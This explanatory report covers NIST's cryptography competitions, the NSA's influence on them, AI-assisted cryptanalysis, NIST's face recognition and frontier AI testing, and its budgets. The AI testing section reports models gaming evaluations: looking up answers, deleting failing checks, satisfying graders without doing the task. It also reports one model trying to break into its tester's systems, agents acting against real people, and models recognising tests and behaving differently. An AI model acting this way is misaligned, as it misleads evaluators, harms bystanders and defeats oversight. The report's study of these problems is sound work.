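NIST asked the NSA at the start whether it objected to the competition, and it did not. The NSA also decided not to enter a cipher, which spared NIST some embarrassment, because many people would have thought the contest was rigged if the NSA had won. The NSA tested how the finalists would perform in hardware, and NIST published the results.

If the NSA had found a classified weakness in a candidate, NIST might have had to reject it without saying why. According to Smid, the two agencies discussed this problem, found no good answer, and went ahead hoping it would not arise, and it never did. In 2003 the government approved AES for secret information and, with its longer keys, for top secret information. The NSA would hardly have accepted that if it had known of a weakness that other countries might find.

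An adviser would find it hard to get a backdoor into a design chosen this way, because the designs come from rival teams, who must publish and explain them. Rijndael's lookup table, for example, follows from a short formula, so nobody had to wonder where its numbers came from, as people had with DES. An adviser can still recommend one design over another, but NIST has to defend its choice with arguments that the losing teams will check. The main remaining danger is an adviser who knows an attack nobody else has discovered, as the NSA once did with differential cryptanalysis, and favours a design that is vulnerable to it. Having many people independently try to break the designs makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

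NIST held no open competition for random number generators, so no losing team had a reason to look for flaws in Dual_EC. John Kelsey, who later co-wrote the standard containing Dual_EC, and Niels Ferguson, who helped expose it, had both worked on Twofish, a finalist in the AES competition, so the difference between the two processes was not mainly in the people involved.

### SHA-3 and a change after the contest

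NIST opened its next competition in November 2007, for a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Software uses the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered a file or signed document. In October 2012 NIST chose Keccak, whose designers included Daemen, as the basis of the new standard, SHA-3.

The trouble began in August 2013, when NIST proposed changing Keccak, the winner. At each step, Keccak mixes part of the message into one portion of a 1,600-bit block and keeps the rest of the block, called the capacity, out of an attacker's direct reach. A larger capacity makes some attacks harder but leaves less room for the message, so the function runs more slowly. For a 256-bit fingerprint, Keccak's designers had submitted a capacity of 512 bits. NIST suggested 256, which would have let each step absorb about 25% more message data.

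The smaller capacity would have reduced the number of attempts needed to find a message matching a given fingerprint from about 2^256 to about 2^128. NIST reasonably argued that finding any two messages with the same fingerprint takes about 2^128 attempts at either capacity, which is already far out of reach. Keccak's designers supported the change.

But the contest rules had required the higher level, and some rival teams had presumably given up speed to reach it. A few weeks later, newspapers reported on the NSA's efforts to weaken standards, which made NIST's proposal to lower a security level look much worse. By November NIST had returned to the original capacities, and it issued the standard in August 2015. The proposal was probably harmless, but the competition's credibility did not extend to a change NIST proposed afterwards. Critics could stop the change because NIST had announced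 it before finishing the standard.

### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most online connections. In August 2016 NIST published draft requirements for replacements, and it accepted 69 entries the following year. It picked four winners in July 2022 and issued standards for three of them in August 2024. ML-KEM, based on an entry called Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures. In the summer of 2026 NIST was still preparing the fourth, a signature standard based on Falcon.

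All the standards except SLH-DSA depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest distance between two points in such a grid is extremely hard. These standards use lattices with extra repeating structure, which makes keys much smaller but might also give attackers something to exploit.

When NIST picked the winners, it kept four other candidates for further study. One was SIKE, which relied on a different kind of mathematics and had been open to public attack since 2017. Within weeks of the selection, two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke it. *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*, in *Ars Technica*, describes the attack as a complete break using one traditional computer.

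The attack on SIKE is good evidence that public attack works, since outsiders found the flaw before NIST had standardised anything. It is also a warning, because SIKE had survived three rounds and nearly five years of scrutiny, and the attack drew on a theorem from the 1990s. If NIST had moved faster, it might have standardised SIKE.

### Bernstein's case against NIST

The most persistent critic of the post-quantum competition has been Daniel Bernstein, who helped design the entries SPHINCS+, which became SLH-DSA, and NTRU Prime, which lost to Kyber. He therefore had a stake in the result, but so did most people with the skill to criticise it.

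Bernstein also argued in 2023 that NIST had overestimated how hard Kyber is to break. NIST's lowest security category requires an algorithm to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Each step of an attack on Kyber involves some arithmetic and some reading from a huge memory, and Bernstein said NIST had multiplied the work these two require when it should have added it. If the arithmetic takes 2^25 operations and the reading takes as much work as 2^35 operations, the total is slightly more than 2^35. Multiplying them gives 2^60, which makes the attack look about 33 million times harder than it is.

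Dustin Moody, who led the project at NIST, replied that NIST disagreed with the analysis and that there was no scientific certainty on the question. He maintained that the smallest version of Kyber met the requirement, but NIST recommended a larger one. Bernstein (2025) later told an internet standards group that one family of attacks had improved by more than ten bits, or a factor of about a thousand, and that NIST should withdraw its comparisons with AES. Even by his figures, nobody can break Kyber today. But the estimated difficulty of breaking it keeps falling, which is a fair reason to want a larger margin, and NIST partly concedes this by recommending the larger version.

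Bernstein's other complaint is about the NSA. He requested NIST's records in March 2022 and announced a lawsuit that August in a cr.yp.to blog post, *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022). In a second request, *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* on MuckRock, he writes that NIST produced nothing in response to the first until he sued. He also sued over the second request, and by November 2025 the government had released records in both cases.

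His summary of them, *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, lists eleven NSA employees who belonged to what NIST publicly called its own post-quantum team, and says they outnumbered NIST's members. The two agencies met privately in 2016. In 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document praising lattices as well studied. An NSA employee also supplied the claim that NewHope, a rival lattice design, was never more secure than Kyber, and NIST's public report repeated it almost word for word. NIST had described the NSA's role as reviewing the report and offering "minor editorial feedback", and said it based its decisions on public information.

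The records make it hard to accept NIST's claim that it had "shown all our work", especially since it had promised openness after Dual_EC. The NSA seems to have influenced NIST's comparison of Kyber with NewHope, and comparing candidates is the part of an open competition that a private adviser can influence most. But the records do not show that the NSA weakened Kyber, which outside researchers designed and published, and being on a mailing list does not mean the NSA made decisions. NIST could have avoided most of this criticism by publishing the NSA's comments as it received them.

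Most current systems combine ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so an attacker has to break both. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms* reports Bernstein's October 2025 claim that the NSA and its British counterpart want standards bodies to endorse using post-quantum algorithms alone.

### AI joins the attackers

In 2022 NIST also called for more signature schemes, mainly to depend less on lattices. It advanced nine candidates to a third round in May 2026. One was HAWK, a lattice scheme with short signatures, and NIST asked for more analysis of the unusual problem its security rested on.

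Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice after 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For a small test version, it cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Doubling the key size would have restored the security but removed most of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack used well-known tools. He concludes that too few people have ever studied such problems to be sure that no good attacks remain.

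AI has also helped to catch false alarms. In June 2026 four researchers suggested another attack on HAWK. By their account, the work required would grow only as about the cube of the scheme's size, so doubling the size would mean about eight times as much work. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes using AI models to program the attack over two days. When the size doubled, a quantity closely tied to the work grew about 360-fold. One of the researchers, Cong Ling, accepted that an assumption had been wrong.

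AES has fared much better. The same Anthropic model made an attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack still requires 2^105 chosen messages, and the full cipher has at least ten rounds. The model found the improvement in about a week, and two people needed nearly a month to check it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

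In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack relevant to the new standards that uses the structure of Kyber's lattice. Kyber's designers had written that the best known attacks made no use of this structure, a statement Bernstein had singled out that June on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that if the standards were scaled up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

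At the sizes used in practice, the attack is far less efficient than older ones. The journalist Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take more than 2^1000 operations, and that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company. The panel still expects researchers to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, using the highest security level they can manage and combining them with algorithms based on different mathematics. This advice supports Bernstein's view on combining algorithms, whatever the NSA's motives.

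### What the method costs and what it needs

| Competition | Opened | Entries accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 15 | Standard in 2001 |
| SHA-3 | 2007 | 51 | Standard in 2015 |
| Post-quantum | 2016 | 69 | First three standards in 2024 |
| Additional signatures | 2022 | 40 | Eight candidates left in late 2026 |

The latest round should take about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026), so a standard is unlikely before 2028. NIST runs the process with a small team. Its report on the previous round's 14 candidates has 16 authors. Bernstein believes the released records show that NIST often left a submission to a single employee, who summarised it for the others. Outsiders do most of the work, but NIST still needs enough experts to judge what they send in.

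The spending seems to have been worthwhile. A study that NIST sponsored in 2018 estimated that AES had returned at least 29 times what it cost, counting only the benefits to 74 organisations that supplied usable numbers. Its highest estimate was nearly 2,000 times, but that depends on extrapolating from a small survey to much of the economy.

Not every standard or test can go through a competition like this. NIST can safely publish a good cipher because it stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. But a developer that publishes an AI model gives away its product, and a tester that publishes its questions partly spoils the test. Competitions also need capable outsiders, and the Bureau found too few when it first called for ciphers in 1973.

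Those outsiders must also be willing to publish what they find. This was a safe assumption when most of them were academics who needed papers, but some of the strongest attackers now work for AI companies. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found other cryptographic weaknesses and were withholding the details. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but outsiders cannot yet check this.

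## Testing AI products, from face recognition to frontier models

NIST cannot test face recognition software as openly as it tests ciphers. It relies on sequestered test data, which it withholds from the developers being tested, so outsiders cannot check the results by rerunning the test. The industry has still accepted NIST's face recognition results, even though they sometimes embarrass it. That makes this work the agency's best precedent for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, although only part of the method applies to them.

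### How the face recognition tests work

Developers voluntarily send their software to NIST and give it permission to publish the results. NIST staff run the software exactly as submitted on photographs the developers have never seen, then publish the scores under each developer's name. NIST does not set a pass mark or endorse any product.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software declares a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so either rate alone is a poor measure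 of accuracy.

Suppose NIST tests one program, at one threshold, on two groups of people, always pairing members of the same group:

| Group | Same-person pairs | Wrongly rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs | Wrongly accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| B | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

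People in group B fail to unlock their own phones twice as often as people in the other group, but a stranger from group B is a hundred times as likely to unlock a group B member's phone. A researcher who gave each group its own threshold, so that both had a false match rate of 0.001%, would not see the hundredfold difference. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), most academic studies hid the difference in roughly this way, although nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody.

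### The demographic study of December 2019

By then, critics were accusing face recognition of racial bias, often citing two studies of a different kind of software, which guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Grother and his colleagues at NIST tested face recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, which NIST said made up a majority of the industry. The 18.27 million photographs they used, of 8.49 million people, came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

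The team used four sets of images: police mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and snapshots from border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the other sets, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited itself to 24 countries that had seen little long-distance immigration.

Most of the algorithms worked better for some groups than others. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. When the software compared two good portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots they were most common among American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children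 and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training matter, but the team did not investigate causes.

False non-matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate of any group in the mugshots, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

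The team also tested searches for one face in a large collection, using 1.6 million mugshots. At a false match rate of 0.001%, such a search would wrongly flag about 16 people, so operators need a much stricter threshold than for unlocking a phone. False matches also matter more in these searches, because they can make an innocent person a suspect. Black women had higher false match rates. But a few developers, including Idemia, supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference between groups, and the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

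### Why the industry accepted the results

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasised that exception. It argued that the technology worked better across racial groups than the press had reported, that the most accurate products showed "undetectable" differences, and that important government programmes used those products. Its paper, *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, called the results a snapshot in time.

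Some of this was fair, because if one company can remove the difference, it is not inherent in the technology. But the "undetectable" results came from searches of large collections, and most of the algorithms in the study did perform differently across groups. The accuracy of the best products doesn't help a police force that has bought one of the worse ones.

Other critics had objected that NIST's good-quality portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues answered that they had found differences even in good portraits. But they used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, so they could not measure how large the differences are in those images. They also tested prototypes, which might differ from the products on sale. They advised buyers to test their own systems on their own images.

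The trade group did not attack the test itself, and called NIST's programme "the world's most respected evaluator of facial recognition algorithms". The companies' competing interests probably helped. In 1953 Jess Ritchie had a strong reason to discredit the laboratory, because it was judging the product his business depended on. In 2019 NIST published a separate result for each algorithm, in more than 1,200 pages of charts, and the companies that did well wanted customers to believe the results. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami, so good vendors did not share the blame for bad ones. Independent research also supported the main finding. For example, a team at the Florida Institute of Technology had run four algorithms on mugshots and found more false matches for African Americans than for white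 people.

The lack of a pass mark also made the study easier to accept, since no company lost the right to sell anything, but it weakened the study's effect. According to Grother and colleagues, nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics.

NIST had been giving developers demographic results for one-to-one matching since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences between groups. In 2019 its staff could say only that this "may have happened in some cases", because developers who entered the tests mainly wanted to reduce false non-matches overall. NIST planned to change how it reported scores to push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. Idemia had publicly described how it removed the difference, which gave its rivals an example, but the industry's acceptance of the study is not evidence that they followed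 Idemia's method.

### What changes when the developer keeps the model

In a face recognition test, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on data it holds. Developers of frontier models usually keep the model on their own servers and give testers a connection to it. The secret test questions then pass through the developer's computers, and the testers have to trust a promise not to store them or train on them. The developer also controls the timetable. NIST can run a face recognition algorithm again next month, but a pre-deployment evaluation of a frontier model may have to finish before the company's launch date. A written agreement could set a minimum period of access and forbid the company to keep the questions, but a voluntary programme cannot force any company to sign one.

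Frontier tests also become outdated quickly. A set of programming problems can't be used to distinguish models once they can all solve it, whereas a photograph that developers have never seen stays useful for years. Published findings age just as fast. NIST's main account of how models cheat on its tests dates from late 2025 and covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

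Some results are dangerous to publish. If a model works out how to break into a type of network, publishing the transcript would convince sceptics but also help criminals. Testers can release a summary instead, but readers then have to take more on trust. The federal centre halted its public reports in June 2026, and the NSA's test for frontier models is classified.

The tests can also do harm. In August 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs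 as they happened, and resumed most testing by October. The new limits are sensible, but they may make the tests less like a real attack.

### Models that cheat

An AI agent can look for unintended ways to score well on a test, whereas a face recognition program only compares the two pictures it receives. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes the cheating that the federal centre found when it used an AI tool to search its old test logs.

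Some models looked up the answers to test tasks. One test, Cybench, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a secret string of text. Competitors had posted solutions to many of the puzzles online, and the centre found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by looking one up, and one in which o3 did. In another test, agents have to fix real bugs in public software that programmers have since fixed. In two of its 498 tasks, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software and read the fix. The centre also discovered that it had accidentally left one Cybench answer in a file that the agents could open.

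Other models satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. It instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data, and the grader recorded a success. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 repair tasks by, for example, deleting a failing check or adding code that handled only the test cases.

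Successful cheating was rare on most of the centre's tests, at about 1% of tasks for o4-mini, but failed attempts were much more common. Every model the centre checked tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once. The tool may also have missed some cases. NIST warns that reading a sample of transcripts may not catch behaviour this rare, and that the threat may grow as models get better at finding loopholes.

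The centre did not try to decide whether a model knew it was breaking the rules. NIST argues that the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, not the model's, because a model that looks up an answer has not shown that it can solve the next problem. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that do the work as intended. The effect on scores can be large. When the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many public tests, models' scores fell by about 15%.

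The centre probably gained more credibility than it lost by publishing all this, including its own mistake with the file. But its staff could publish it only because they had kept full logs, and they were correcting results they had originally counted as successes.

UK AISI has since seen more extreme behaviour. In July 2026 it described a cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

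### Models that recognise the test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. People typically oversee an AI agent by having another model review its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

Testers cannot rely on a model to flag a suspected test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites earlier UK AISI tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, presumably when asked whether a situation was a test, but it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

 

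Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to take an improper shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it shows how a safety test could make a model look better than it is.

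OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. A model might, for instance, think the test rewards finishing a job when it rewards heeding a warning.

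So a tester can't correct for this by lowering every score by a fixed amount. Anthropic's own audits of another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The obvious remedy is to compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did, but only the developer has the records of real use, so an outside tester would need even more of the developer's cooperation to make the correction.

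### NIST's new methods

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that applies the face recognition method to AI more broadly. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral host for tests on sequestered data. Some participants supply private datasets and tasks, and others submit models. NIST runs the models and publishes the scores of each named model, with a measure of uncertainty. It promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government material.

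The platform is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks. The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they do not test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. A company with a valuable secret model may be unwilling to submit it, and NIST will have to watch for firms that supply both a test and a model that takes it. For measuring ordinary products, though, the design has most of the features that made the face recognition tests work.

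NIST has also been writing guidance for other testers. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about tests that a computer runs and marks. It said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Separate statistical guidance, summarised by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is exactly 90%. If those questions are a random sample of a much larger collection, its accuracy on the whole collection is plausibly between about 84% and 96%. Two models that score 90 and 93 may therefore be equally good.

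The hardest quantity to measure is uplift, or how much a model adds to what someone can already do. In November 2026 the federal centre published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February.

Testers can measure uplift directly with the kind of comparison that Allen Astin wanted from the owners of battery fleets. They give half of a group of novices the model and let the other half use only ordinary sources. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Such trials are expensive, and so slow that a new model may come out before they are over. For weapons, testers must also substitute a harmless task, which may be easier or harder than the real one. Question sets are much cheaper, but they measure the model's knowledge, so testers have to guess how much a novice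 could do with it.

### Scale AI's chemistry test

One such set comes from Scale AI, a company working with the federal centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released DualChem in October under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. The government chose chemistry as the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

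Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The refusal results are useful information about safeguards, but the accuracy figures don't measure uplift because they don't show what a novice could have found without the model.

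Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. NIST hides its photographs for the same reason, but it gets them from government agencies and has no face recognition product to sell. Scale sells testing to companies and governments, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a large stake in Scale in 2025. Scale also told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any other field the government cares about, so it has a commercial interest in the government liking this one.

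Scale has real expertise, and none of this is evidence that it slanted the questions, but an outsider who suspected a slant could not easily check. The centre could reduce the problem by holding the questions itself, having its own staff run the models, and commissioning a second set of questions from someone with no stake in the results. These steps all take people and money, and the centre has a small budget.

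## Budget cuts, staff losses and who pays

NIST needs money to hold its own test questions or to hire a second expert to check the first. The agency's money or staff came under sudden threat in 1953, 1995 and 2025. Its laboratories have survived so far, but they have lost people and cut back a service that the whole computer industry relied on.

### The weapons laboratories leave in 1953

The National Bureau of Standards spent about $50 million in 1952, and 85% of its programme was defence research. The armed services paid the Bureau to develop guided missiles and proximity fuzes, which detonate a shell or bomb near its target.

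Mervin Kelly's committee, which reviewed the Bureau after Astin's dismissal, advised the government to move the Bureau's weapons work to the Department of Defense. It wanted the Bureau to do more basic measurement research and the armed services to keep paying for work that did not involve weapons. In September 1953, four divisions moved to the Army and the Navy. The Bureau's staff fell from more than 4,000 to under 3,000, and it lost more than half of its income.

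Military money had protected the Bureau, because it made the staff's threat to resign that April more serious. But it had also distorted the Bureau's work. A laboratory with one dominant customer tends to hire for that customer's problems, and the customer can take the work elsewhere. The transfer left the Bureau smaller and less dependent on the military. For 2026, NIST expected its work for other agencies to equal only about 9% of its appropriation, excluding earmarks.

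### The attempt to abolish the Commerce Department

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and many of them wanted to abolish the Department of Commerce. At NIST their main target was the Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky research with companies. Its budget had grown from $10 million in 1990 to $431 million for 1995, more than the budget of NIST's laboratories. Opponents argued that investors were better than officials at choosing promising technologies, and that companies as large as IBM did not need public money for research that would earn them a profit. Defenders replied that investors neglect research whose benefits spread to competitors, which is a good argument for some public funding but not evidence that NIST was choosing the right projects.

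These objections hardly applied to the laboratories. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fix the standard of weights and measures, and no company could expect to profit from maintaining reference units for its rivals. The plans for breaking up the department kept changing, but the main ones came to propose moving the laboratories rather than closing them. The department also contained the weather service, the census and the patent office, which all had their own defenders and would have had to be moved elsewhere.

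The abolition bills failed, and in December 1995 President Clinton vetoed a spending bill that would have ended the grants. Congress then cut the grant programme to $221 million for 1996 and kept the laboratories' money roughly level. In 2007 Congress replaced the programme with a smaller one. The laboratories survived partly because politicians could tell them apart from the grants, although sharing an agency with the grants had exposed them to the attack.

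### Dismissals and departures in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to press reports summarised in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The plan covered probationary staff, who are typically in their first year. Cutting probationary staff affects new units most, however good their work is, and the AI Safety Institute and the office distributing semiconductor subsidies were both new.

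Far fewer people were dismissed in March than planned. Axios (2025) put the number at 73, of whom 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and none had technical jobs. It is unclear why the plan shrank. Several technology trade groups raised concerns within a week (Broadband Breakfast, *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns*, 2025), but the dismissed staff had already left.

The courts offered dismissed staff uncertain protection. A federal judge in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office could not order other agencies to fire people. The ruling specifically concerned agencies such as the National Park Service, and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reports one dismissed employee's complaint that NIST apparently thought the ruling did not apply to it. Later that month, judges in California and Maryland ordered several agencies to reinstate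 probationary staff, in some cases only temporarily, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025).

Most of the people NIST lost in 2025 were not dismissed. AIP counted more than 700 departures over the year, nearly ten times the number of dismissals in March. Only about 80 people took the government's deferred resignation offer, which let them resign and keep their full salary for several months. Across the government, that offer accounted for about half of all departures.

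Some of those who left had skills that few others at NIST shared. At least ten people left the Computer Security Division, which develops NIST's encryption standards, in one round of departures. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that he expected the loss of "critical institutional knowledge" to reduce the amount and influence of NIST's security research. NIST's lack of an elliptic-curve specialist during the Dual_EC affair makes his prediction plausible. When only one or two people understand a subject, a single retirement can leave the agency as dependent on outsiders as it was then, and a bigger budget the next year will not immediately restore the knowledge.

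Many of the managers were temporary too. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) listed leadership changes that June. Seven of the eight officials named were acting, including Burkhardt as director, the chief financial officer and the chief counsel. Acting heads can keep an agency running, but they are probably less willing to begin a long project or refuse a request from the Secretary. NIST has since gained a permanent director, Arvind Raman.

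NIST also cut the posts in its laboratory account from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. But it planned for slightly more total staff time, equivalent to 2,281 full-time staff compared with 2,218, so it apparently expected to fill some of the remaining vacancies.

### Requests and appropriations

The President's budget is only a request, and Congress has so far rejected most of the cuts to NIST. The table uses figures from Gates and Szakal, in millions of dollars.

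| Fiscal year | Stage | Laboratories | Total without earmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | 857 | 1,157 | 1,157 |
| 2026 | White House request | 707 | 832 | 832 |
| 2026 | Enacted | 844 | 1,184 | 1,847 |
| 2027 | White House request | 729 | 854 | 854 |
| 2027 | House proposal | 725 | 1,025 | 1,300 |

Earmarks make some of the comparisons misleading. NIST (2025) described the 2026 request as about $628 million below the 2024 level, but $303 million of the difference was earmarks. Without them, the cut was $325 million, still more than a quarter. Similarly, NIST's total funding rose by 60% in 2026, while funding for its laboratories fell by $13 million.

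The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* summary said that Congress had rejected "draconian, misguided funding cuts". This was mostly true for the laboratories, since the White House had wanted to cut their funding by $150 million. Their overall budget fell only slightly, but the division of money within it changed more. In the figures NIST sent to Congress, core measurement work fell from $389 million in 2025 to $332 million in 2026, while emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum science, rose from $154 million to $203 million. Some of this may be relabelling, but NIST had told its visiting committee that it would protect the administration's priorities and spread the cuts over the rest.

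The House proposal for 2027 shows the risk of relying on Congress. It would give the laboratories slightly less than the White House requested, while adding $275 million of earmarks and saving a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. This is nearly the reverse of 1995, when Congress spared the laboratories and cut the industrial grants. The likely reason is that the manufacturing programme has centres in every state and earmarks go to projects that individual members have asked for, whereas NIST's main laboratories are in Maryland and Colorado.

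The Senate had not agreed to this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* draft, published in November 2026, includes $1.1 billion for NIST.

Late funding decisions cause trouble even when the amount is good. The 2026 fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, but the President did not sign the appropriation until 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending the money. Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026) explained that Congress had passed only a stopgap law for 2027, funding the government until 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warned in November that the final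 amounts were still unsettled. A laboratory in this position will find it hard to promise a specialist a job or start a three-year test.

A shortage of repair money has also gradually harmed NIST's buildings. A 2023 National Academies report estimated that repairing and modernising them would cost about $500 million a year for at least 12 years. Congress provided $128 million for maintenance and repairs in 2026, and both the White House and the House have proposed cutting this to $88 million in 2027. According to Gates and Szakal, $54 million of that would go on annual operating costs, leaving $34 million for work on roofs, lifts and the controls of the laboratory where NIST makes its most precise measurements, among other things.

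### The case for the cuts

The administration argues that NIST wastes money and has pursued a "radical climate agenda", according to *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026). MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, reported that the administration's 2026 budget request objected specifically to awards for developing school or college climate curricula. Supporters of cuts also have a reasonable case against the manufacturing programme. Small companies benefit directly from its advice and could pay for more of it, and Congress originally expected the centres to operate without federal money after six years.

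These views could lead a voter to support ending the awards and the manufacturing programme, but they do not explain most of the cuts proposed for the laboratories in 2027. The largest would take $53 million, about a fifth of the funding, from fundamental and applied measurement research. Quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third, even though the administration calls both priorities. AI is the only programme whose funding would rise by more than an inflation adjustment, from $56 million to $73 million, and it would gain 34 posts.

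The proposal would not abolish any posts in the programmes whose budgets it cuts, so on paper the savings would have to come mainly from equipment, materials, contracts and unfilled jobs. A laboratory can work like this for a while, but its scientists will find it harder to produce good measurements.

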